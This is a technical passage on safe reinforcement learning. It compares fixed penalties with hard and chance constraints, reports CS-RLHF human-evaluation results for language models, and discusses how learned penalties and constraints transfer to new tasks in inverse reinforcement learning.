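Few prohibitions are absolute. Most people would accept a driver crossing a solid line to avoid a child, and a city that accepted no risk of a traffic death could not allow cars. On this view, every prohibition has a finite weight. Choosing a limit δ implies that weight without stating it, as the earlier calculation of harm showed, whereas setting an explicit penalty lets people see and challenge the judgement. Using the same penalty in two buildings also keeps decisions consistent, while using the same δ can mean giving up 20 units of reward to avoid a breach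 in one and 70 in the other.

This is a good argument when the designer trusts the reward. But many agents learn their reward from people, and the learned value can be wrong. If a faulty model scored Short at 1,000, a penalty of 50 that had worked before would no longer stop the robot, while a chance constraint would be unaffected. Scobee and Sastry consider it more natural to express a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians as a hard constraint than as a penalty. A hard constraint can express that no error in estimating the value of a delivery should outweigh a pedestrian's safety, even if that safety doesn't have infinite weight.

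### A fixed penalty for language models

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from October 2025, replaces the adjusted price of Safe RLHF with a fixed one. Its objection to adjusting the price is that training becomes unstable and meets the cap only on average over many versions of the model, and a developer cannot merge those versions into one. The proposed method, CS-RLHF, maximises

R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d)

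with λ held constant. The penalty applies only above the cap, so the model gains nothing by reducing cost further once it is below. If the reward never exceeds R_max, then a price of λ ≥ R_max / ε ensures that the best policy exceeds the cap by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best policy that meets the cap. The proof also needs rewards that are never negative. If they range from −R_max to R_max, the same argument works with twice the price.

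The cap still applies to average cost, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. With the same kind of cap in the table, the delivery robot takes Short at any price because Short's mean cost of 0.8 is below the cap.

CS-RLHF also changes the cost model. To avoid the errors that come from comparing one harmless response with another, it trains the model on 2,500 responses labelled simply safe or unsafe. The researchers tested each change separately, and people judged the responses:

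| Cost model | Price on cost | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, above the cap only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjusted | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed, above the cap only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by about 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one, so the penalty's value depends heavily on whether the cost model recognises harm. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 677 to 455 on harmlessness and by 602 to 503 on helpfulness, with the rest tied. On 120 adversarial prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but CS-RLHF's own cost model judged their safety.

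These results do not establish that a fixed penalty weight is better than an adjusted one of the same size. In a separate test, an adjusted weight that ranged from 3 to 10 left many responses to adversarial prompts unsafe, while a fixed weight of 30 made all responses safe by the cost model's standard but noticeably less helpful. The difference may come from the higher weight. The researchers chose their final λ by trial instead of from the theorem, so the designer must again set the trade-off. A very high weight can also make training difficult. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the gradients grow in proportion to the weight while the policy violates the constraint.

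### Moving to a new task

A penalty that produces the right behaviour in one environment can fail in another. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a constraint with learning a correction to the reward. Suppose one route earns 2 but crosses an unsafe state, another earns 1, and the expert takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state explains this choice, because it reduces the first route's reward to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe route earns 2.5 and the safe route earns 0.5. With the same penalty, the unsafe route earns 1, which is still more than the safe route, so the agent takes it. An agent that had learned to treat the state as forbidden would take the safe route.

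Yue and colleagues found this in four grid worlds after raising the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubling the frequency of random moves. In the modified worlds, the learned penalties led to unsafe policies, while the learned constraints kept costs near zero. Multiplying the reward while holding the penalty fixed is a severe test of a penalty, but a realistic one if the agent will later work on more valuable tasks. The advantage of constraints is smaller when the cap is above 0, because a learned cost function then no longer rules out any particular state. Qadri and colleagues showed that constraints also transfer imperfectly when the dynamics change.

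Learning the constraint separately takes more data. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. The real difference may be smaller, since these are upper bounds.

Hugessen and colleagues argue that the separation is unnecessary during learning. If multiplying a permitted cost function by any positive number gives another permitted one, the agent can learn the product λc directly with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. On five simulated robots, their improved version earned more reward before the first violation than a standard constraint-inference method and had fewer violations on most measures. It also used a different algorithm to train the policy, so the simpler formulation may not explain the whole gain.

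The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a cost as a penalty and then apply it as a constraint in a new task, with a new penalty weight. The unsafe policies in the grid worlds came from keeping the old weight. Reusing a cost this way is easiest with a cap of 0, which does not depend on the scale of the cost. For a higher cap, the designer has to separate the cost c from its weight λ, and Liu and colleagues note that finding the right λ amounts to solving the original constrained problem.

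### When the reward is unknown too

Most constraint-inference methods assume that the agent already knows the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they do so because many combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same demonstrations. Suppose a courier always avoids a courtyard by taking a detour that lowers the reward by 2 units. The courtyard may be private, or the courier may dislike its cobbles enough that crossing would lower the reward by 3 units.

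Suppose a courier avoids a cobbled courtyard, and a robot thinks it equally likely that the courier dislikes the cobbles or that the courtyard is private. Crossing would gain the robot 5 units, before subtracting for the dislike or for any harm from a breach. If the courier merely dislikes the cobbles, crossing is still worth 2 units, but if the courtyard is private, crossing is a breach. A chance constraint at δ = 0.10 forbids crossing because the probability of a breach is 0.5. A planner that maximises average reward crosses if the harm of a breach is below 7 units. Assuming a known reward that omits the dislike would leave only the explanation that the courtyard is private, which could make the robot needlessly cautious, while assuming that there are no constraints would leave only the dislike.

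The robot can learn more by watching the courier when more is at stake. If the courier still goes round when the detour carries a penalty of 20, a penalty of 3 for crossing cannot explain the choice, but a penalty of 25 could. Each refusal to cross can only raise the smallest penalty consistent with the courier's behaviour, so no number of refusals can prove that a prohibition is absolute. A deliberate crossing in an emergency would show that the prohibition is not absolute.

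The two explanations lead to the same behaviour when the robot could gain no more than the gains the courier refused. They lead to different behaviour only when the robot could gain more, which is also when a transferred penalty fails. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the related argument that rewards transfer to new tasks more efficiently when they are learned with safety represented explicitly. Observing several couriers with different goals would also help tell the explanations apart, because if they all avoid the courtyard, a shared prohibition is a better explanation than a coincidence of tastes. If the courier can answer questions, the robot can ask whether the courtyard is private.
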